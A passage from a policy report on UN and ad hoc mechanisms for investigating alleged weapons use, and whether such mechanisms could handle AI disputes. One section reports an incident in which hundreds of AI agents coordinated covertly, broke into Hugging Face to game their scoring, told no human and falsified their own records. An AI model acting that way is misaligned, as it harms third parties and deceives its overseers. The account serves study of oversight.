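The UN then reviewed its own performance. UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* (2015) called the mechanism effective, impartial and objective, which is unsurprising because UNODA runs it. Angela Kane, then the UN's disarmament chief, was a little more critical in a briefing summarised by UNODA (2015), asking for improvements in how the UN starts and coordinates missions, works with partners and trains people. In response, the UN set up an internal task force to coordinate its departments, but this would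 not help when a host government spends five months negotiating.

### Is it ready for a biological attack?

Brackmann and colleagues conclude from the 2022 rehearsal that the mechanism is ready to investigate an alleged biological attack. Nineteen experts from 16 countries interviewed patients, took samples, negotiated with officials and dealt with a hostile press, while ten observers watched. The experts understood the procedure well but were weaker at interviewing and planning, and they needed a clearer understanding of the UN task force's role. The mechanism also has no agreed set of specialised equipment, so someone has to obtain the equipment for each mission.

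The exercise is decent evidence that a trained team would know what to do once inside a country, but weaker evidence on other points. UNODA chose the participants partly because they had already taken the basic course, so they came from the best-prepared part of the roster. They met difficult border guards, but the fictional government had invited them and wanted their help. The planning exercise had taken place two years earlier, so nobody learned whether a team could leave within 48 hours.

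Brackmann and colleagues acknowledge that they all helped to organise or evaluate the exercise. In the other main readiness study, Jakob, Kloth and Mergler also find the mechanism operational, but all three worked on the 2025 paper too. The two studies should therefore count as roughly one opinion, though the researchers are well informed and open about the gaps in training and funding.

Participants in the Stimson Center workshop, who had worked on missions in places such as Syria, Libya and Iraq, were more pessimistic. They advised planners to assume hostile conditions in any future investigation. In their experience, a president's promise of access often meant little to the official at a checkpoint, and customs officers sometimes confiscated essential equipment. A UNSGM team has no power to force its way past these officials, so it has to negotiate at every step and be prepared to return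 with nothing.

Alleged biological attacks are even harder to investigate than chemical ones. Unlike sarin, plague occurs naturally, so a positive test does not show that anyone released it. Investigators have to look for signs that a natural outbreak would not explain, such as nearly identical bacteria in patients who live far apart, or a disease that appears in the wrong season. Doctors and health officials may have destroyed some of the evidence while trying to stop the outbreak, before the team arrives. Interviews can then be as important as samples, but few microbiologists know how to question frightened witnesses.

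The mandate covers the use of weapons but not their possession, a gap that better training cannot close. If a government were secretly growing plague bacteria for a weapon but had not released any, the Secretary-General could not send a team under the 1987 resolution. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, other states could complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member could block an investigation, or call a consultation among the convention's members. States have tried a consultation twice, over Cuban accusations against the United States in 1997 and Russian accusations against the United States and Ukraine in 2022. Neither reached a conclusion, because a conclusion would have needed the consent of both the accuser and the accused.

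### The dispute over the rules

Russia has tried since 2020 to reopen the guidelines. Its first draft resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee stated that allegations of biological weapons use belonged solely under the Biological Weapons Convention. That would have sent them to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The committee rejected the draft by 67 votes to 31, with 63 abstentions. Iran voted for the draft as a whole but against the paragraph on the Council, because it considered the Council too much under Western influence.

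The October 2022 version, which Russia sponsored with Belarus, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela, was much milder. The draft, the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* (2022), would have had the Secretary-General ask members whether the guidelines needed updating and report back a year later. It mentioned the Security Council only in the preamble, in a reminder of resolution 620. This draft also failed, by 65 votes to 30, with 77 abstentions.

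The sponsors' stated case was reasonable. Biology has changed enormously since 1989, and the guidelines call for periodic reviews that take account of members' suggestions. Experts updated the technical appendices in 2007 but left the main text unchanged. The opponents replied that only the Secretary-General could start a revision, and that the text was general enough to have worked in Syria. Some also saw the proposal as an attempt to cast doubt on a working mechanism.

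Russia's request for members' views looks harmless by itself, but the rest of its campaign made it suspicious. In 2021 and 2022, at meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, Russia also proposed a separate procedure for investigations through the Security Council. Opening the guidelines to negotiation among 193 governments would have given Russia another chance to give the Council a role. But more governments abstained than voted on either side, so many may have seen some merit in a review, or at least did not want to pick a side.

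Russia was still promoting the idea in 2024, with the support of 13 other states. China's position is less clear. It co-sponsored the 2022 draft, but Chinese institutes ran a laboratory test for the mechanism that same year and another in 2024, which suggests that Beijing wants to influence the rules rather than shut the mechanism down.

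## Could a UN mechanism of the same kind investigate AI disputes?

The UNSGM covers only chemical and biological weapons, so the Secretary-General would need a new mandate to investigate an AI dispute in the same way. No government or research group appears to have published a plan for such a mandate. The design below is therefore inferred from the UNSGM, and nobody has tested any part of it.

Governments that want the UN to do more have mostly asked for something bigger than an investigative mechanism. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of the most advanced AI models. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported it at launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They want UN members to consider a new international body that would write standards, make it possible to check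 compliance and call governments together once AI systems reach certain capabilities. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call, and it creates no agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but he wants to keep the options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because it comes under the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*. A mechanism that starts up on request would be a much smaller step than an agency and would not need a treaty.

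*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a United Nations University working paper, argued that the UN should focus on building norms and consensus because its capacity for technical oversight is limited. A roster partly answers this objection, since the UN borrows its chemists from member states and could borrow AI engineers too. The paper's warning against copying any existing institution for AI is harder to answer.

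### What rule would it investigate?

The UNSGM's investigators can rely on a century-old ban on using chemical and biological weapons, which binds nearly every state. There is no equivalent ban for AI. Governments have not even agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, which the UN has discussed for years. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that in 2025 governments were still arguing over whether to keep the word "lethal" in the description.

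The existing mechanism would already cover one AI case. If a state released a pathogen that someone had designed with AI, the Secretary-General could send a team under the 1987 resolution, which applies however the weapon was designed. But the team would be looking for evidence of an attack, and nobody knows whether an AI company would give it the records of what the designers had asked a model.

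For other cases, the General Assembly could ask the Secretary-General to investigate any report that an AI system had caused serious damage in another country, whether or not a breach was alleged. This would cover all 193 UN members without a treaty, and it would suit disputes over the planned US-China incident channel. The weakness is that a team might establish what happened and still find that the accused state had broken no rule.

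The Assembly would also have to set a threshold for opening an investigation. Chemical attacks are rare, but computer intrusions happen every day, and the Secretary-General could not investigate them all. A death, or a hospital out of service for a day, might be enough. The accuser may not know whether an AI agent or a human hacker was responsible, so it should only have to show reasonable grounds for suspecting AI.

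A limit on developing AI would be a much worse basis for a UN mechanism. According to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026), two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. An agreement between those two could matter a great deal without binding anyone else, and the other 191 UN members might reasonably ask why the UN should police it. The two could agree to let the Secretary-General appoint investigators, but that would be closer to a panel for one dispute than to a UN mechanism.

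Wider participation would take time. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, found that 118 countries were party to none of the AI governance efforts it sampled, and only seven were party to all of them.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the United States has accused Russia and North Korea of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 parties, while Russia has accused the United States over laboratories in Ukraine. The UNSGM cannot investigate the accusation about the laboratories, because it covers only the use of weapons and a state can break the convention by developing them. An AI mechanism limited to investigating use would likewise be unable to investigate breaches of many of the proposed AI rules.

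### Who could ask for an investigation?

Under the United Nations guidelines, any member state with information about an attack can report it, even if it took place in another country. An AI mechanism could copy this rule. A company would then have to persuade a government to make a request on its behalf.

The guidelines list what a report of a chemical attack should contain. For an AI incident, a report might include the affected systems, the times of the intrusion, the network addresses involved, copies of the logs and any instructions or code the attacker left behind. The accuser should also explain why it blames a particular state, which will be awkward if its evidence comes from its intelligence agencies.

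AI investigations would need an extra step at the start. As soon as a plausible report arrived, the Secretary-General could ask every government and company involved to stop deleting logs. The request would not be binding, but the accused state could comply without revealing anything, so a refusal would look bad. If the logs were kept, the parties could argue about access without losing the evidence in the meantime.

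### What would replace the laboratories?

The experts could come from a roster, as they do under the UNSGM, but it would probably be even more lopsided. Rich countries have about 500 teams that respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to figures from UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*.

In an AI case the samples would be digital records instead of soil or blood, and the question would be which model, if any, had produced the actions in them. The blind testing that the UNSGM uses could carry over fairly directly:

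1. The team copies the victim's logs and computes a hash of each file on the spot, so that any later change will be obvious.
2. It mixes these records with others from different AI models and from human hackers, and gives each set a code number.
3. Two laboratories work separately. They run known models in a replica of the victim's network and compare the behaviour with the coded records.
4. A third laboratory does the same if the first two disagree.

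Suppose a laboratory receives ten coded sets and knows that five come from the suspected model. Its chance of picking the right five by luck would be 1 in 252. Success would be good evidence that the laboratory can recognise the model, but it would not show who was running the model. The test would also require a copy of the model or access to it, and a military that had used an unreleased model would be unlikely to provide either.

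Unlike soil samples, digital samples don't run out, and the accused state can have a perfect duplicate to test for itself. But a hash can only show whether the records changed after the team took them, not whether the victim invented some entries beforehand.

Government AI security institutes, such as Britain's, are the most obvious candidates. They have experience testing dangerous models and can handle secrets. Government ownership need not disqualify them, because Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory also belongs to a government. Other governments would find it hard to dismiss a conclusion that institutes from rival countries had reached independently.

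University clusters would be better for checking a developer's account of a training run. Many universities could afford the 16 or so H100s needed to re-run a small sample of it. But few could protect the model weights from a foreign intelligence service, so an accused state would have good reason to object.

Independent evaluators probably have the most relevant experience, but they usually depend on a company's cooperation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI asked the research organisation METR to assess the agents' behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* described METR's review as brief and limited to specific questions. METR had said that the review was not a full investigation of the root cause. A UN mandate could cover broader questions, but the company would still control most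 of the records.

The UN would have to test its chosen institutions before a dispute arose, as it now does for the UNSGM's laboratories. It would also have to repeat the tests often, since a method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's.

### No vote, but no right of entry

The General Assembly has created AI bodies without the Security Council. It set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 without a vote. Six months later it approved the members by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and Russia voted in favour. US opposition alone therefore wouldn't stop the Assembly from creating an investigative mechanism. China's vote for a panel of scientists is only weak evidence that it would vote for investigators.

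Once the mandate existed, the Secretary-General could start an investigation without asking the Council. The permanent members would still have some influence, because any of them can veto a Secretary-General's reappointment. Much would also depend on who holds the office, and António Guterres's successor may be less keen on independent oversight than he is. Guterres, who leaves at the end of 2026, asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year at an AI summit in Barbados on 23 November, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

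Like the UNSGM, an AI mechanism created by an Assembly resolution could ask the accused state to admit investigators but could not compel it to. The mechanism would have one main veto point, compared with four in the MIRI draft, but a state that refused access could still keep investigators away from most of the evidence.

Under the UNSGM's guidelines, if the team can't reach the site, the Secretary-General should look for evidence in neighbouring countries. If that fails too, he or she can assess whatever the accuser sent, while making clear that nobody could verify it. The Secretary-General should then keep following events in case the team can enter later.

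This fallback could work better for some AI incidents than it does for gas attacks. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network may pass through rented servers in several countries, so a country with useful evidence could be on another continent. If Ireland and Singapore each held records of the same connection, investigators could use them to check the victim's account without entering the accused state. They would still need consent from Ireland and Singapore, but neither government would be accused.

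### The disputes it would suit

The table assumes that the accused state refuses entry and everyone else cooperates.

| Accusation | Evidence elsewhere | What a team could probably establish |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-enabled attack on a foreign hospital | The victim's logs, records from servers in other countries | What happened and perhaps which model did it, but not who ordered it |
| A concealed AI incident that did damage abroad | The victim's logs, the date of the damage | That the incident happened, but not when the government learned of it |
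| A military strike without human approval | Weapon fragments, witnesses | That the strike happened, but not who or what approved it |
| An undeclared data centre | Satellite images, chip sales records | That a large site probably exists, but not what it does |
| A secret training run | Perhaps a former employee | Very little |

The mechanism would best fit an attack on a hospital, because the victim controls the site and wants investigators there, as Iran did in the 1980s. The team could begin work at once, and its report would be useful even if it named nobody. For example, it could rule out an ordinary technical fault or show that the accuser's evidence did not match records in other countries. An accused government that believed criminals had used a stolen model might even request the investigation itself, as Armenia did.

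A secret training run is the worst fit. It has no victim, and samples may not leave the country. Even on the UNSGM's ideal timetable, the team could leave as late as three days after the complaint. A 28-hour run on 10,000 H100s that began when the complaint arrived would have ended almost two days earlier.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board has examined ways to detect such runs. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* says the options include auditing how developers use their computing power, requiring them to register large training runs, and building verification tools into the hardware. All of these would have to be running before an accusation was made, and a mechanism with a roster and a few permanent staff could not operate them.

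Whistleblowers would be the mechanism's best source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart think states could set up whistleblower programmes in less than a year, with asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. But somebody has to run those channels all the time, because an engineer who wants to report a secret project can't wait for a government to request an investigation.

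A forbidden model may become easier to investigate once its owner uses it. If the owner sells it or uses it to attack a foreign network, outsiders can at least test how it behaves. They still couldn't prove how much computation went into it, because a developer with better methods can reach the same ability with less.

### Could the UN's scientific panel do the job?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already has experts, a UN mandate and a secretariat, but it was not set up to conduct investigations. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it the task of assessing "existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel publishes one summary report a year, along with shorter briefs on subjects it considers necessary, and may not prescribe policy.

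The resolution gives the panel no power to visit a site, demand documents or examine a complaint against a state. It can consult outside experts informally, but nobody has to answer its questions. The resolution also limits it to non-military AI. That would exclude a dispute over human control of weapons, which Trump and Xi discussed, and probably an AI-enabled attack by another country's armed forces.

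The panel's membership would help in other ways. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality, so Americans and Chinese together hold at most four seats. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel's independence is still disputed. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that it had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed.

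The Hugging Face attack shows how much the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can do. On 21 September 2026, about two months after the attack, the Panel published a brief on what had happened and what the incident implied about human control of AI. UN officials had no power to review or approve the findings, according to the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

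In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relied on METR's investigation, wider research, and accounts that OpenAI and Hugging Face had published. If an accused state kept everything secret, the panel would have little to assess.

The Assembly could give the UN's AI panel investigative powers, but this would probably be a mistake. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a body has to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. If the panel accused governments of lying, it would struggle to get their cooperation on its annual report.

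The panel could do more good by helping to write the rules. The UNSGM needed a small group of experts to turn a one-page mandate into working procedures, and an AI mechanism would need the same. The panel could review the research on recognising a model from its behaviour, suggest which records companies should keep, and explain how certain a finding can be. All of this fits its present mandate, as long as it presents options and leaves the choice to governments.

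Governments will have two chances to raise the idea at the UN. They will hold their next Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. The General Assembly may then reconsider the panel's terms during its 82nd session, which opens that September, and could create a separate investigative mechanism at the same time.

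## What can a panel of experts set up for one dispute achieve?

Once a dispute arises, governments can appoint a few specialists to investigate it, without a permanent agency or a standing UN mandate. No government appears to have done this for AI yet, so the best evidence comes from three weapons disputes and one AI incident in which a company invited the investigators.

### Who can create a panel, and with what powers

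Two governments can create a panel by themselves. In October 1904, a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers in the North Sea and killed two fishermen. The Russians said they had seen torpedo boats. Britain and Russia agreed to let five admirals establish the facts, one each from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary. The admirals reported in February 1905 that there had been no torpedo boats, and Russia paid compensation. The two governments were arguing over whether the shooting was justified. The United States and China might have a similar argument if an AI agent from one country damaged a hospital in the other.

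A panel of this kind has whatever powers the two sides give it. The UN Security Council can give a panel more power by ordering every state to cooperate with it. To do so, the Council needs nine of its 15 members to vote in favour and none of the five permanent members to vote against. The General Assembly can create a panel without risk of a veto, but it cannot order anyone to cooperate.

None of these panels has a police force, so if the accused state refuses to let investigators in, even those sent by the Security Council have to work from outside.

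### The Joint Investigative Mechanism in Syria

The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria had no mandate to name those behind chemical attacks, so on 7 August 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify them. Russia, Syria's ally, voted in favour, and its ambassador said the new body would help to answer the open question of who was responsible, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015). Syria's ambassador denied that his government had ever used chemical weapons and blamed terrorist groups. States probably found it easier to agree on a panel while nobody officially knew whom it would accuse.

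The resolution required Syria to give the investigators access to any place, person or material they considered relevant, as long as they had reasonable grounds. But the mandate lasted only a year, and it covered only attacks in which the fact-finding mission had found that chemical weapons were used or probably used.

Setting up the panel was slow. After the Council voted to create it, the Secretary-General had 20 days to propose terms of reference, and the Council meant to answer within five. The Secretary-General's statement welcoming the Council's authorisation is dated 11 September, five weeks after the vote (UNODA, *Secretary-General welcomes authorisation by Security Council*, 2015). The panel then had to hire staff, and it first named attackers on 24 August 2016, more than a year after the vote.

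Three people led the panel. In 2017 they were Edmond Mulet, a Guatemalan diplomat, Judy Cheng-Hopkins, a former UN official, and Stefan Mogl, a Swiss specialist in chemical weapons. They had a staff of about 23, with investigators in The Hague and a political office in New York. They paid outside laboratories and forensic institutes to do work the staff could not.

According to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017), its investigators listed every explanation they could think of for each attack, including those that governments had suggested, and collected the evidence for and against each. They accepted an important fact only if independent sources confirmed it. They also looked for circular reporting, in which several sources seem to agree but have all copied the same one.

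The case of Umm Hawsh, a village where mustard agent injured two women in September 2016, shows the method at its simplest:

1. Doctors judged that the women's blisters were at least 12 hours old when they reached hospital, which helped to fix the time of the attack.
2. Experts examined a mortar shell stuck in the pavement and concluded that it was home-made and had a range of one to two kilometres.
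3. The angle of the shell and the damage to the women's house pointed to a launch site east or south-east of the village.
4. Islamic State fighters held the ground to the east at the time.

The panel concluded that Islamic State was responsible. It started on the case in May 2017 and reported that October without visiting the village.

Khan Shaykhun was much more contentious. Sarin killed around 100 people there on 4 April 2017, when rebels held the town. The investigators tested eight explanations, including that the rebels had staged the attack to discredit the government, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017). Across the two cases, they interviewed more than 30 victims and witnesses and had experts check more than 250 photographs and videos. They also consulted specialists on the crater, the plumes of smoke, the spread of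 the gas and the chemistry of sarin. They wrote that they were "confident" that Syria had released the sarin, according to the Associated Press report in Arab News. Syria and Russia rejected the finding.

The panel attributed six attacks in all. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* lists four by the Syrian government and two by a non-state group (Islamic State). The panel probably did not set out to convict one side, since it blamed both.

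### How Russia ended it

The panel's mandate was due to run out on 17 November 2017, three weeks after the Khan Shaykhun report. The Council voted on four proposals to extend it.

| Date in 2017 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | American: one more year | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | American: one more year, with some concessions on methods | 11 | 2 | 2 |
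| 16 November | Russian: renewal with new demands on methods, put forward by Bolivia | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 17 November | Japanese: 30 more days | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Russia vetoed the American and Japanese proposals, and the Russian one did not get enough votes. The panel closed that night.

Russia's criticisms had some substance. The panel had never been to Khan Shaykhun and could not show who had handled every sample between the attack and the laboratory. China and Egypt also wanted site visits, and Ethiopia voted for renewal but had doubts about the conclusions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*. The investigators stayed away from the town because an armed group that the UN lists as terrorist controlled it, the fighting continued, and someone had filled the crater with concrete. They did not reach the Syrian airbase at the centre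 of the case until October, six months after the attack.

The timing makes it hard to believe that the panel's methods were Russia's main concern. Russia cast its first veto two days before the report came out, after asking the Council to wait until members had read it, according to the United Nations. It also vetoed Japan's proposal, which would have given the Secretary-General 20 days to suggest improvements to the panel's methods. Russia said it would accept an extension only if the Council first corrected the panel's fundamental flaws, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017).

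The panel had already blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks in 2016, and the Council, including Russia, still renewed its mandate that November. The sarin case was worse for Syria, because the country had supposedly given up its chemical weapons in a deal that Russia had helped to arrange, and the United States had bombed the airbase over the attack. An ally may tolerate some findings against the accused state, then end the panel when a later one is too damaging.

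The panel's conclusions still stood after it closed, and the OPCW's own attribution team later took over its task. But for about seven months, no international body was dedicated to naming those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, although a UN human rights inquiry with a much broader mandate kept working. The OPCW team published its first finding nearly two and a half years after the panel closed.

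### The panel on North Korea

The UN panel on North Korea lasted much longer. The Security Council created it in June 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, to investigate breaches of the sanctions on the country. It was broader than a panel for one dispute, but it had the same legal basis, a temporary mandate that the Council had to renew every year. By the end it had eight experts, including one Russian and one Chinese citizen.

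The experts could not investigate inside North Korea. They studied satellite images, shipping records and company registers, asked governments for information, and examined cargo that other countries had seized. In 2013, for example, Panama stopped a North Korean ship with Cuban weapons hidden under sacks of sugar. The experts travelled to Panama, inspected the cargo and concluded that the shipment broke the sanctions.

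Russia and China could influence the panel long before either tried to close it. The experts' reports went first to a committee of all the Council's members, any of whom could hold up publication. In September 2018 the American ambassador accused Russia of pressing the experts to remove evidence of Russian violations from a report. The panel also depended on an annual vote, which gave the experts a reason to consider how members would react to what they wrote.

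By early 2024 the experts were investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining. Russia argued that the sanctions were outdated and wanted them to lapse unless the Council renewed them each year. The panel closed on 30 April. In its last weeks, three of its experts went to Kharkiv to examine the remains of a missile that had hit the city in January. They identified it as North Korean but could not independently establish who had fired it.

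Russia could end the panel with one veto because the panel needed a new vote every year. It could not end the sanctions this way, because they have no end date and the United States could veto any resolution to lift them. A veto would therefore protect an investigation, rather than end it, if the investigation continued until the Council voted to stop it.

In October 2024 eleven countries set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. They were the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Nobody outside the group can veto its work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team estimated that North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million artillery shells and rockets in 2024, as well as at least 100 ballistic missiles and more than 11,000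 soldiers. Its second report, in October 2025, covered cybercrime. The team estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency in the first nine months of 2025.

These findings are detailed, and the team could probably draw more freely on its members' intelligence than a UN panel could. But the team consists of the United States and ten of its allies and partners, and Russia dismisses it as illegitimate. It was harder for Moscow to dismiss a UN report that a Russian expert had helped to write. The team was also slow to start, publishing its first report 13 months after the UN panel had closed.

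For AI, a group like this would be the easiest kind of panel for the United States to organise. If the United States accused China of a secret training run, US allies could pool their satellite images and chip sales records within weeks. China would have no reason to accept the result, and the other governments whose opinion mattered might not accept it either. China could also set up its own panel of partner countries in response.

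### The panel that never started

The Joint Investigative Mechanism and the North Korea panel at least started work, but an investigation Russia requested in October 2022 never began. Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. Both countries denied it, and the United States said its funding for the laboratories supported public health. After the consultation among the Biological Weapons Convention's members that September proved inconclusive, Russia invoked Article VI of the convention, which lets a member complain to the Security Council and obliges the others to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. No state had used the article since the convention took effect in 1975.

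Russia proposed a commission of all 15 Security Council members, to report by the end of November, about four weeks later. This would have been a panel of governments, with no guarantee that anyone on it knew any microbiology. Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the two accused, would both have had seats.

On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. It received two of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto. UN disarmament officials had told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and Russia was invading the country it was accusing.

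Most of the Council was unwilling to support the request, which suggests that the vote stopped an accusation few members found convincing. This weakens the episode as evidence against the veto. But the United States could have stopped the investigation by itself even if Russia had brought strong evidence. The ten abstentions also left the accusation formally unexamined, and Russia went on repeating it.

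### The Hugging Face investigation

In the AI case, OpenAI, whose systems had caused the damage, wanted outsiders to examine the incident. In July 2026, the company was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. Many of the agents found a way to communicate with one another, which they were not supposed to be able to do, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face's systems.

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is their joint report, and both organisations published it. It answers seven questions that the three investigators had agreed with OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000,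 to analyse the records.

No government took part, and no state was accused. OpenAI consented to the investigation, chose the period it would cover, supplied the records and could remove any non-public information from the report. The case therefore shows what outside experts can learn when the organization under investigation cooperates, but not how a reluctant government would behave.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. By the end they had about 1,300, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

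The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents used the shared message board, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They were looking for a way to cheat, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scoring worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. A few considered telling a human, but none did.

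The investigators sent OpenAI a first draft three days after they arrived, warning that they could not yet draw confident conclusions. On their second visit, they tested how complete their records were by picking messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and found that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. When the investigators ran the test again on 100 messages, they traced 99 to an agent, though a few of those matches were only likely.

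Wijk and colleagues discovered only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. They would have missed this if they had stopped after two days, as planned. They found falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small experiments, and could not rule out more skilful forgeries.

An AI panel in a dispute between states could use the same test for missing records, which compares two sets of records that should match. An accused state could pass the test by deleting entries from both sets, but the victim would normally hold one of them. If the hospital's logs showed 100 intrusions and the accused state's records accounted for only 20, the panel would know that it had not seen all the records.

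The investigators could not check OpenAI's statements that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and had gone on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, because both matters were outside the agreed scope. The scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. METR has said that a full inquiry into root causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

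There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught several mistakes and found that the model tended to describe the other agents' behaviour too charitably. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not sure they would have noticed. In a dispute between states, the accused state could reject the whole report on the grounds that a rival country's AI had written the analysis.

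The report came out on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement with OpenAI and about six weeks after the attack. That is very fast by the standards of arms control. The Joint Investigative Mechanism had not yet agreed its terms of reference after four weeks. OpenAI's comments and redactions took up the last week. The investigators stated that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. But they also admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

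A commenter on the online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* thought OpenAI's terms were much too restrictive. They wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if companies would not agree to it. That could work within one country, but there is no international legislature to pass such a law, so states would have to write the terms into their agreement before an incident.

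### Making a panel harder to block

In all four cases, experts were easy to find. The panel on Syria could consult specialists on craters and sarin, and OpenAI could bring in people who already knew how AI agents misbehave. A permanent agency would struggle to keep someone on staff for every possible question. But a panel can exist only if someone agrees to create it, and if its mandate is short, someone has to agree to renew it after it has made enemies with its findings.

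The second problem is easier to fix. Egypt's ambassador argued in November 2017 that the Council should keep its decision on renewing a mandate separate from its debate on the findings. Governments could do this by letting a panel work until it delivers its report. They could also let the panel continue until the Council votes to close it, as with the North Korea sanctions, so that any permanent member could veto its closure. But governments would be more reluctant to create a panel they could not easily end, and Russia might never have voted for the Syrian one on those terms.

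Setting up a panel is harder, but trade law offers a model. At the World Trade Organization, a country that complains about another's trade practices gets a panel unless every member, including the complainant, agrees that it should not. If the two sides cannot agree on the panellists within 20 days, either can ask the organisation's director-general to choose them. The accused country can delay the panel by one meeting but cannot prevent it. These panels also decide legal questions, which an AI panel need not do.

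Even this system let one country block the process. The United States stopped new appointments to the trade organisation's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses before a panel can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to a body with no judges. An AI panel that reported only facts would avoid this problem, because it would issue no ruling to appeal against.

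The United States and China could write a version of the trade rule into their planned incident channel. Each would name, say, ten specialists in advance, and a complaint would automatically create a panel of two from each list and a chair from a third country. If the two governments could not agree on a chair within a week, someone they had both accepted beforehand would choose one. The panel could enter data centres only as far as the governments allowed, but it could start examining the victim's records without waiting for the accused government to approve an investigation.

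## Could rival states inspect each other?

Two rival governments can also send their own officials to inspect each other's sites, without involving a chair, a council or a secretary-general. The United States and the Soviet Union began doing this in 1988, when each had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at the other. No third party approved the inspections or judged the results.

Such arrangements are reciprocal, so each side has to accept at home whatever it demands abroad. This keeps the demands modest. In early 1987 American negotiators wanted the right to inspect suspicious places anywhere in the Soviet Union at short notice. When Moscow seemed ready to agree, Washington dropped the idea, because its own intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet officers inspecting their facilities. The treaty that followed allowed inspections only at listed sites.

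### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

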